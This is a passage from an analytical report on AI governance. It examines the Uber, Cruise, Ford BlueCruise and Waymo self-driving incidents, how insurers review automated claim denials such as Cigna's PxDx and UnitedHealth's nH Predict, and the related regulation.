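| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected the woman; the software classed her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The software classed her as an unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | Her classification switched back and forth between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classed her as a bicycle, at first standing still, then moving along the next lane |
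| 1.5 | 43.8 | It classed her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | It classed her as a bicycle in the car's path; steering round her was no longer possible, and a one-second suppression of braking began |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ended; the car sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the steering wheel |

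At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 350 feet from the woman and could easily have stopped. But the software discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept treating her as something new, with no direction of travel. Its designers had also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, and it didn't predict that she would be in the car's path until it was too late.

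Uber had added the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the operator got no warning that the delay had begun. Afterwards the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would slow gently rather than braking hard to lessen the impact.

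A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began. Braking as hard as its settings allowed would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The reduction is small because the settings also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Uber later quadrupled that limit, which would have cut the impact speed to a little over 20 mph, a speed a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

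The Volvo also came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled this whenever its own software was driving, without fully replacing what it did. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements, its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British research group, the car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber's engineers resolved the technical conflicts in about nine months by moving their radar to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system would take priority.

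The operator, whom prosecutors later charged, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and in the final six seconds she looked up only about one second before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing factors, which it attributed to Uber's inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to watch a machine less carefully the more reliable it seems. Uber's safety plan relied on operators to monitor the automation, which people do very badly, according to research the NTSB reviewed.

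### A thousand staff and no safety manager

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff, including 254 vehicle operators in Tempe who reported to 16 supervisors. It had a list of core values but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, did the safety manager's job as well as running the tests.

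In September and October 2017, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until then, one person had watched the road while the other noted the car's odd behaviour on a laptop. A new tablet made note-taking quicker, so Uber combined the jobs, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no second person was there to object if the operator used a phone.

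Engineers switched off Volvo's automatic braking to avoid radar interference and delayed Uber's own to avoid false alarms, and managers removed the second person to put more cars on the road. All three decisions relied on the remaining operator to catch whatever the automated system missed, and it was nobody's full-time job to notice this.

The division also had rules it didn't always enforce. Using a phone while operating a car was supposed to mean dismissal. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators doing it, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. A camera filmed every operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's videos before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and received a reward for her performance in late 2017. Uber's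 policy also required a drug test after a crash, but her supervisor, who came to the scene, didn't ask for one.

Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the company trained them with motorised dummies that acted as pedestrians. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. One part of the division was preparing its staff for jaywalkers while another wrote software that did not account for them. Vaughan found similar structural secrecy at NASA.

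Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. By then it had turned Volvo's braking back on and removed the one-second suppression. It had also updated the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to account for jaywalkers. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a newer version began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

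The division put two people back in each car and limited time at the wheel to four hours a shift. A new camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber set up a safety department independent of the developers, under someone with long experience in the field, and let any employee ask for testing to stop. It expected to finish a full safety management system in 2024. In December 2020 it agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another self-driving company.

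Uber had few outside rules to follow in 2018. It had moved test cars to Arizona in late 2016, after California revoked their registrations because Uber had refused to apply for permits. Arizona required no application. Under federal guidance, developers could submit safety self-assessments voluntarily, but only 16 had done so by the time of the NTSB's report in 2019, while 62 held testing permits in California. No federal standard required emergency braking, so Uber broke none by switching off Volvo's system.

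Uber gave its self-driving division plenty of engineers and cars but very little safety expertise. This supports the neglect hypothesis's claim that the wrong people oversee side projects, but not its claim that companies give those projects too few resources.

### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

GM bought the self-driving company Cruise in 2016 and owned about 79% of it in early 2024. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco junction and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull out of traffic, as it was programmed to do after such a collision, and moved forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath. The hazard resembles those in ISO 21448, since pulling over is sensible after many collisions but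 was dangerous here.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told the authorities. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Cruise filed the lawyers' report with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators (Cruise, 2024).

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer worked out from remote data that the car had probably dragged the woman, and posted this in a 77-person chat channel. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00 that covered the dragging, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. The inquiry concluded that over 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise briefed NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that morning, and that some of them gave the briefings.

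Nobody at either briefing mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. An engineer played it over a poor home internet connection, and the picture froze or went blank. Nobody asked about the dragging. Notes from a preparatory meeting record the deputy general counsel's view that the car's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly", yet according to the talking points, she was to tell NHTSA that Cruise had found no fault in the car's response.

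That afternoon Cruise's staff showed the video to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, this time without technical trouble. The officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff confirmed that it had. Two of the four Cruise employees in the room had never seen the full video. Cruise's press team was still telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

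Shortly after noon, engineers and safety staff showed senior leaders a chart of the car's movements and asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided the evidence did not justify doing so, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

He had some grounds for this, since Cruise's cars had driven over five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. But a low crash rate gives little guidance on what a car should do once someone is underneath it, and Cruise later recalled all 950 of its driverless systems to correct how they respond after a crash. Cruise kept carrying passengers in San Francisco until the DMV suspended its permit three weeks after the crash, and then stopped driverless operations everywhere.

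Cruise was better equipped than Uber had been. Its safety staff recognised the danger within hours and raised it with the chief executive, but they lacked the authority to stop the cars themselves. Cruise also had a written playbook for serious incidents, but one interviewee said staff "aborted" it because it took too much manual work. Leaders disbanded the crisis team within a day. A paralegal was mainly responsible for Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA, and the first two left out the dragging.

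The inquiry blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that anyone had set out to deceive the regulators. However, the lawyers did not interview the regulators and could not establish which video the DMV had seen, and some contractors who were at the scene did not speak to them. They left the safety of Cruise's cars and operations to engineering specialists, and their remit did not cover GM's supervision of its subsidiary. On that subject, the report says only that Cruise "largely operates independently of GM". The report is therefore good evidence about one company's conduct over a few weeks, but it cannot show whether closer control by GM would have prevented the crash.

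Ten months later, the finding on intent looked too lenient. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced that Cruise would resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation, according to Claims Journal (2024), and agreed to a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Two months earlier, it had accepted a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA and promised a plan to improve its reporting, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 and eventually paid $112,500.

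These penalties total about $2.1 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, so the fines can hardly have mattered financially. Losing the permit was more serious, because Cruise could no longer carry passengers in its main market. When GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It moved the technical work into its own driver-assistance programme.

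### Ford's BlueCruise

BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, steers and controls speed on approved highways, but the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible for the car. Ford offered it as an option on ordinary Fords from the start and left robotaxi work to Argo AI, a separate, partly Ford-owned company that closed in 2022. If being close to a carmaker's main business made AI safe, BlueCruise should have fewer obvious safety gaps than Uber's test cars.

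The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024. In San Antonio, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on BlueCruise hit a stationary car at almost 75 mph and killed that car's driver. In Philadelphia, another Mach-E on BlueCruise hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and killed the drivers of both. In each crash, the vehicle directly ahead of the Ford had just swerved out of the way, and neither the Ford nor its driver braked.

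The San Antonio driver was looking at the car's touchscreen, and the Philadelphia driver was impaired and probably using a phone. Ford had anticipated inattention and installed a camera to track the driver's eyes. The system sounded an alert after a long look away, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without an alert. It also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

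Ford also let drivers turn off automatic emergency braking and didn't require the speed-control system to be active during hands-free driving. According to the NTSB, poor integration of those two systems allowed the car in Philadelphia to speed through a work zone and contributed to the crash. The board thought the Fords' collision-avoidance systems probably couldn't handle stationary cars at night at highway speed anyway.

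As Uber did in Tempe, Ford relied on a person to catch the software's mistakes and pointed a camera at that person. Ford's camera at least worked in real time, whereas Uber's mostly recorded video that nobody watched. Ford's design flaws show that a long-established carmaker can misjudge how people behave around automation, but they don't show how its engineers arrived at those flaws.

BlueCruise has stayed on sale. The NTSB recommended that Ford curb speeding and improve driver attention, and called for stronger federal guidelines and better crash data, but it cannot enforce any of this. In *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, Dnistran reports Ford's figure of a billion miles in the system's first five years. That is a lot of experience, but drivers use BlueCruise mainly on good highways, where fatal crashes are rarer than elsewhere. The NTSB also found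 that Ford's data links did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off, so the company may not know how many crashes there have been.

Carmakers are also changing how they separate their AI units from their main engineering. GM brought Cruise's work in-house. According to Levin's *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*, Ford built its next BlueCruise through a subsidiary, Latitude AI, and says the system prepares the way for supervised door-to-door driving. Latitude began with former Argo staff. Its separate name will matter less than whether it follows Ford's usual safety procedures.

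### Waymo's record

Unlike carmakers, Waymo has no car business to support it. It began as a Google project in 2009 and worked on the technology for over a decade before opening a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In late 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week.

Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

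The company did this analysis itself and chose which human drivers to compare against. A different choice could move the figure by several points, but only a very poor one could produce a gap that large if there were no real difference. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, few enough that one bad crash could change the comparison.

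A good average can also hide a serious weakness in unusual situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

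Recalls are ambiguous evidence of a company's safety culture. A company that looks hard for defects will find more of them, and Waymo's nationwide pause went further than California had required. But a second freeway pause in one year suggests that Waymo had returned to freeways before it knew enough about how its cars could fail there. Waymo also stopped only after the state had acted, though its staff presumably knew within hours that its cars had entered a closed road. Cruise likewise stopped only after a regulator had stepped in, though its staff knew about the dragging.

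### Separation, mission or regulation

| | Separate from the parent's main business | Main work is driving AI | State permission needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's division | Yes | Yes | None in Arizona |
| Cruise | Yes | Yes | Permits in California |
| Ford's BlueCruise | No, at first | No | None |
| Waymo | Yes | Yes | Permits in California |

Separation alone doesn't explain what happened at Uber and Cruise, since Waymo is just as separate from Alphabet's advertising business. The difference seems to be whether a unit replaces the controls it leaves behind. Uber's division replaced Volvo's emergency braking with something weaker, and had nobody in the role that an independent assessor fills under ISO 26262. Waymo had no controls to inherit from an advertising company, so it had to develop its own, and it had years to do so. This fits the second premise of the inheritance hypothesis, that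 a company's controls have to reach its AI, though Ford's experience shows that they also have to suit it.

A sense of mission explains less, and it can't account for the differences between Uber's division, Cruise and Waymo, which all worked almost entirely on driving AI. At Cruise it may even have done harm, because people who believe that their cars will save lives can easily see bad publicity as the greater danger. Senior staff there felt "under siege" from hostile press coverage while they hoped to expand in San Francisco, and they put their effort into proving that the Nissan had caused the crash.

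Regulation best explains what happened after something went wrong. California could suspend Cruise's permit and bar Waymo from freeways, so Cruise's cars came off the road and Waymo stopped using freeways. The NTSB could only make recommendations to Ford. But regulation doesn't explain why Cruise and Waymo differed, since they drove in the same city under the same agencies. Regulators can also act late because they don't hear about an incident promptly. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency, and would have learned sooner if Cruise had told it.

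Four organisations are too few to settle the matter, particularly as they ran different kinds of system in different years, but Uber offers something close to a before-and-after comparison. After the crash, its self-driving division was still separate and had the same mission, and neither Arizona nor the federal government had introduced a serious test of its safety. Yet within nine months Uber had hired people who understood safety, made them independent of the developers and put a second person back in the car. It could have done this before it sent its cars out, even though self-driving was a side project.

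## Human review of automated decisions at insurers

Health insurers, like Uber with its lone test driver, rely on a person to catch an automated system's mistakes. That person is usually a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer to review claims. Well before insurers began talking about AI, many US states required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer could refuse it on medical grounds. Patients are now suing two of the largest American insurers over whether these reviews still happen.

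### One claim from blood test to appeal

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum traced the bill in a joint 2023 investigation.

1. Cigna, which managed his health plan, received a claim. A claim consists mainly of codes for the diagnosis and the procedure, and the full medical record normally stays with the patient's doctor.
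2. Cigna's software compared the procedure with a list of the diagnoses that justify it. The company calls this process PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The software flags any mismatch for denial.
3. A medical director signed the denial, which called the test not "medically necessary". Former Cigna doctors said that they approved such denials in batches without opening the patient's file.
4. Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test.
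5. He then asked for an external review. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

PxDx applies a fixed rule, while other systems make predictions, such as UnitedHealth's nH Predict, which uses data on similar patients to estimate how long someone will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. A reviewer can check a code mismatch flagged by PxDx against the patient's file in a few minutes. But the file doesn't record how long the patient will need care, so the reviewer has to judge that independently while already knowing the software's estimate.

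### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to read the case. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through its PxDx system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of review in total, compared with 25,000 hours if each claim had taken five minutes.

Reviewers need information as well as time. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims routed for denial lacked even basic details about the patient, such as race and gender. A doctor who sees only the codes the software used will generally reach the same conclusion, however long the review takes.

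The reviewer also has to be competent in the right field. A paediatrician, for example, may know little about stroke rehabilitation. California requires the doctor who refuses care to be competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues.

Finally, reviewers must be free to disagree without being punished. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director. Day said she kept finding errors in case files prepared by nurses, including the wrong name, body part or disease. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file, which prevented an almost certain denial. She said her bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster. Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent on these decisions.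 Day was reviewing requests for care in advance, not PxDx claims, and this is her account of a dispute with her employer. But doctors will learn to put speed first if their company measures it and doesn't measure the mistakes they catch.

### How a low appeal rate hides errors

Suppose an insurer's software flags 100,000 claims a year for denial, including 20,000 that the insurer should pay. Suppose doctors who spend six seconds on each claim catch 5% of these mistakes, and doctors who spend six minutes catch 80%. Suppose also that 8% of wrongly denied patients and 4% of correctly denied patients appeal, and that every appeal reaches the right decision.

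| | Six seconds per claim | Six minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' time | 167 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Mistakes caught before denial | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Denials sent out | 99,000 | 84,000 |
| Wrong denials | 19,000 (19%) | 4,000 (5%) |
| Appeals | 4,720 | 3,520 |
| Denials reversed on appeal | 1,520 | 320 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 32% | 9% |
| Reversals as a share of all denials | 1.5% | 0.4% |

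A manager at the faster insurer could truthfully report that 98.5% of its denials stand, even though nearly one in five denials is wrong, because 17,480 of the wrongly denied patients never appeal. The overall appeal rate in this example is about 5%, the same as Cigna's estimate for PxDx in a corporate document that ProPublica obtained.

The insurer also has little financial reason to review claims more slowly. At $300 a claim, it would pay patients about $4.1 million more under the thorough review, on top of the doctors' salaries. Unlike a bank's bad loans, wrong denials save the company money, unless enough patients appeal or a regulator intervenes.

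The share of appeals that succeed is also a poor measure of the error rate. In the example it is 32%, well above the true 19%, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. It could also be too low if the sickest patients have the best cases but lack the energy to appeal. Some reversals don't reveal a mistake, since a patient may send new records that the first reviewer could not have seen. Insurers can also wrongly reject an appeal, as happened with van Terheyden's first one.

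KFF, a health policy research organisation, has published figures for Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own. In 2023, patients appealed only 11.7% of these insurers' denials of advance approval, and the insurers partly or fully reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials. The insurers therefore reversed nearly one in ten of all such denials. Nobody knows how many of the denials that patients didn't appeal would have been reversed.

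### Cigna's PxDx

The plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in July 2023, allege that Cigna let an algorithm called PxDx deny their claims, although their health plans promised that a medical director would decide. They rely heavily on ProPublica's reporting. Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive who helped create PxDx, told ProPublica that its denials were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse".

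Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It says PxDx speeds up payment for routine, fairly cheap services. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes the company as saying that only a small subset of services goes through the process. Cigna also told Hilton that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm", runs only after treatment, and leaves most patients with no extra cost even when it denies a claim (*California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, 2025). In its formal answer to the court, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law.

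PxDx seems to be a simple matching list that doesn't learn from data. This matters more for Cigna's governance than for patients. If Cigna doesn't regard PxDx as AI, the system may never appear on an AI register, even though Cigna was using it to refuse about 150,000 claims a month.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California has decided only a few points. Its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found no genuine dispute that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter and that these three plaintiffs had not received one. The plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary. The judge also dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits because, as Courthouse News reported, the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms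 that entitled them to the money.

The judge let other plaintiffs proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to them. Cigna had argued that its medical directors make the decisions because they control PxDx. The judge held that a plan requiring a medical director's decision does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was interpreting the plan at a stage when the court has to assume that the remaining allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

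By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides were sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut. They proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent a class of patients, and a deadline in March 2027 for the last papers on that request. The court had set the trial for November 2027.

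### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which began in Minnesota in November 2023, Medicare Advantage patients or their families allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to cut off care in nursing facilities. The suit followed an investigation by the health news site STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*, STAT reported that managers wanted clinical staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a 20-day projection, 1% is less than five hours. Even if managers applied the target to an average over many patients, staff would have very little room to disagree with the software overall.

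UnitedHealth described a different process in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, and about 122 medical directors. Coordinators use nH Predict to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose when to review whether the patient still qualifies for care. They can approve more care but can't deny it. If they are unsure, they refer the case to a medical director, who applies Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Becker’s reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that Optum, UnitedHealth's health services arm, has called the tool "a guide".

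In principle, this design is better than PxDx, because a person must act before anyone loses care and the easy decision is to approve. But nH Predict could influence denials even if no doctor consults it. If it prompts a review on day 17, a medical director may first consider ending the stay that day. Staffing also limits how carefully doctors can review cases. With about 16 coordinators for each medical director, a doctor would have half an hour per case if each coordinator referred one case a day, and seven or eight minutes if each referred four.

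The best-known figure in the UnitedHealth case is also the most misleading, because it covers only denials that patients appealed. *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) correctly reports the plaintiffs' allegation that UnitedHealth reversed over 90% of those denials. On social media this became a claim that the AI had a 90% error rate, which *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) traced to posts presenting the old lawsuit as breaking news. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures were right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 180 to 99,980, because 99,800 were never appealed.

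A US Senate committee's staff report from October 2024 gives a better reason for concern. It found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for advance approval of care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This doesn't show that nH Predict was responsible, because UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software. UnitedHealth also says that its doctors never relied on nH Predict to refuse advance approval.

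The court has not yet decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care. In February 2025 it dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It kept the claims about UnitedHealth's contracts, which say that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions. Both lawsuits therefore depend heavily on the insurers' written promises of human review, and a court could decide them without determining how accurate either system is.

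In its *Order* of 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, the savings the company expected, how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommend care, and what its internal AI Review Board said about the tool. It did not require the source code or the underlying data. The documents could show whether the board ever challenged nH Predict, a question UnitedHealth had argued was irrelevant.

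In August UnitedHealth asked the court, in *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), to let it add a filed-rate defence, the argument that courts should not second-guess rates filed with a regulator. The court agreed on 1 September and, in its *Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. UnitedHealth's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies nearly all the substantive allegations and notes that the court had not certified a class.

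### Why careful people miss errors

Even a well-meaning doctor with enough time is susceptible to automation complacency. In a 2022 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with AI help. Recruiters who reasonably believed they had a very good AI spent less time on each application and judged less accurately than those told theirs was weaker.

Medical training only partly protects doctors from following wrong AI advice. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, doctors trained to use AI scored 73% on diagnostic cases when some of the chatbot's advice contained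 deliberate errors, compared with 85% for doctors given sound advice. Doctors may be more careful with real patients than with test cases like these, but they may be less careful when they have thousands of cases waiting, which none of these doctors did.

Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about inattentive staff who miss the mistakes of models that are mostly right. Airports partly address this problem with scanners that sometimes insert a false image of a weapon into the scan of a bag, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many threats they miss. An insurer could similarly mix claims that it knows to be valid into the batches flagged for denial. A doctor who rejects 50 claims in ten seconds would reject the valid ones too, and the insurer could measure how often this happens.

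### Actuaries, commissioners and supervisors

Actuaries, who calculate what future claims will cost, are insurers' equivalent of a bank's model validators. Their professional standards require them to understand a model's limits and check that it suits its purpose. Regulators in many states also review the resulting prices. But actuaries mostly protect the insurer's solvency and the accuracy of its prices, and wrongly denying a claim threatens neither. Some insurers now exclude AI losses from policies they sell to other companies, so insurers can evidently recognise AI as a risk when they would have to pay for the losses.

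American states regulate insurance, and their commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin that each state can issue to its insurers. States that issue it expect insurers to have a written AI programme, with senior managers responsible to the board, checks on suppliers, testing for errors and bias, and records that examiners can inspect. By late 2025 about half the states had adopted the bulletin. In it, regulators remind insurers that existing laws on unfair trade and claims practices apply to decisions made with AI. The bulletin creates no new offences.

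The NAIC has also surveyed insurers about their use of AI.

| Type of insurance | Year of survey | Companies | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2022 | 193 | 88%* |
| Home | 2023 | 194 | 70%* |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58%* |
| Health | 2024–25 | 93 | 84% |

*Includes companies that only planned to use AI or to explore it.

In the 16-state health survey, 92% of companies said they had governance principles like the NAIC's, yet nearly a third did not regularly test their models for bias. UNESCO's worldwide sample had a similar gap, with many more companies reporting board oversight than an AI register. Regulators ran the insurance surveys, so insurers had good reason to answer carefully, but also to describe their governance favourably.

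To check such answers, the NAIC drew up an AI evaluation tool, which twelve states began piloting in 2026. In its four parts, an insurer reports how widely it uses AI, how it governs that use, which systems are high-risk and what data they use. These are sensible questions, but Cigna and UnitedHealth could both have answered that a doctor makes every denial. An examiner would learn more from how long doctors spent on each case and how often they overruled the software.

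Colorado is trying to measure outcomes. A 2021 law forbids insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other traits. The state's governance rules applied first to life insurers, and in 2025 it extended them to car and health insurers. Life insurers seldom record applicants' race, so a testing rule that Colorado proposed in 2023 would have them estimate it from names and addresses, then compare approval rates. If the gap were statistically significant and at least five percentage points, such as 80% of white applicants approved and 74% of Black applicants, the insurer would have to run further tests to find which data caused it. The testing rule would be harder to satisfy with paperwork than the NAIC's bulletin, but it covers only applications for insurance, so it would not help patients whose claims are refused.

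The federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers in 2024 that they may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. California law already allowed only licensed professionals to deny coverage on medical grounds, and since January 2025 it has expressly barred AI from doing so. Neither rule sets a minimum time for the decision.

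In the European Union, the AI Act classes AI as high-risk when insurers use it to assess or price individuals for life and health cover. This leaves out most claims handling. The European insurance authority, EIOPA, covered much of the rest in an August 2025 opinion, which explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI. EIOPA expects insurers to match their controls to the risk, including good data, records, explanations that suit the audience, and human oversight throughout a system's life. Insurers remain responsible for systems they buy. Because the opinion is based on principles, it covers nearly everything, but supervisors still have to decide how much oversight is enough.

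### Speed and consistency

Insurers have a reasonable case for automation. Patients and doctors want quick answers, and software can approve a straightforward claim in seconds. Software is also more consistent than people, and a patient's coverage shouldn't depend on which doctor reviews the file. *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, describes an experiment in which underwriters at one insurer priced the same cases independently. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

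Muney added that reviews cost money. Processing a denial the traditional way can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a nervous system test to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that this would turn down 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A proper review by a doctor would have cost more than that, so without PxDx Cigna would probably have kept paying these claims. If some of those tests were unnecessary, everyone in the plan would have shared the cost.

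Speed is a much better reason to automate approvals than denials. A patient gains nothing from a fast refusal, and van Terheyden needed both an appeal and an external review to undo his. An insurer can let software approve claims and still have a doctor read every file before a denial, which is roughly how UnitedHealth says it handles stays in nursing facilities. Consistency is valuable only if the rule is right, because a wrong entry on a list leads to a denial for every patient with that combination of codes, whereas a careless doctor's mistakes are scattered.

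Pressure to automate is increasing. In September 2026 Cigna announced a $3 billion productivity programme that includes AI (Parduhn, 2026, *Cigna unveils $3B productivity initiative, including use of AI*). An insurer that believes its automated denials are sound could check them by drawing 400 at random each year, including ones nobody appealed, and having independent doctors read the full files. At six minutes per file, this would take 40 hours. If the error rate were 19%, the sample would measure it to within about four percentage points.

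## Buying AI from outside suppliers

A company that buys its AI can check the results itself. An insurer, for example, can have a doctor read the files of denied claims. But to learn how the supplier built the model or last changed it, the company has to ask the supplier, test the model or negotiate for the information.

The best-documented example comes from US hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model to predict sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals began using the model before outsiders had tested it properly.

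### From need to exit

| Step | What the buyer can see | What only the supplier knows |
|---|---|---|
| Need | How well staff do the job now and what their mistakes cost | Whether similar customers benefited |
| Questions | Accuracy figures, a description of the product, some references | The full training data, disappointing tests, other customers' complaints |
| Testing | Results on the buyer's own cases | How the model was tuned, and often why it gets a case wrong |
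| Contract | The terms on offer | The terms other customers obtained |
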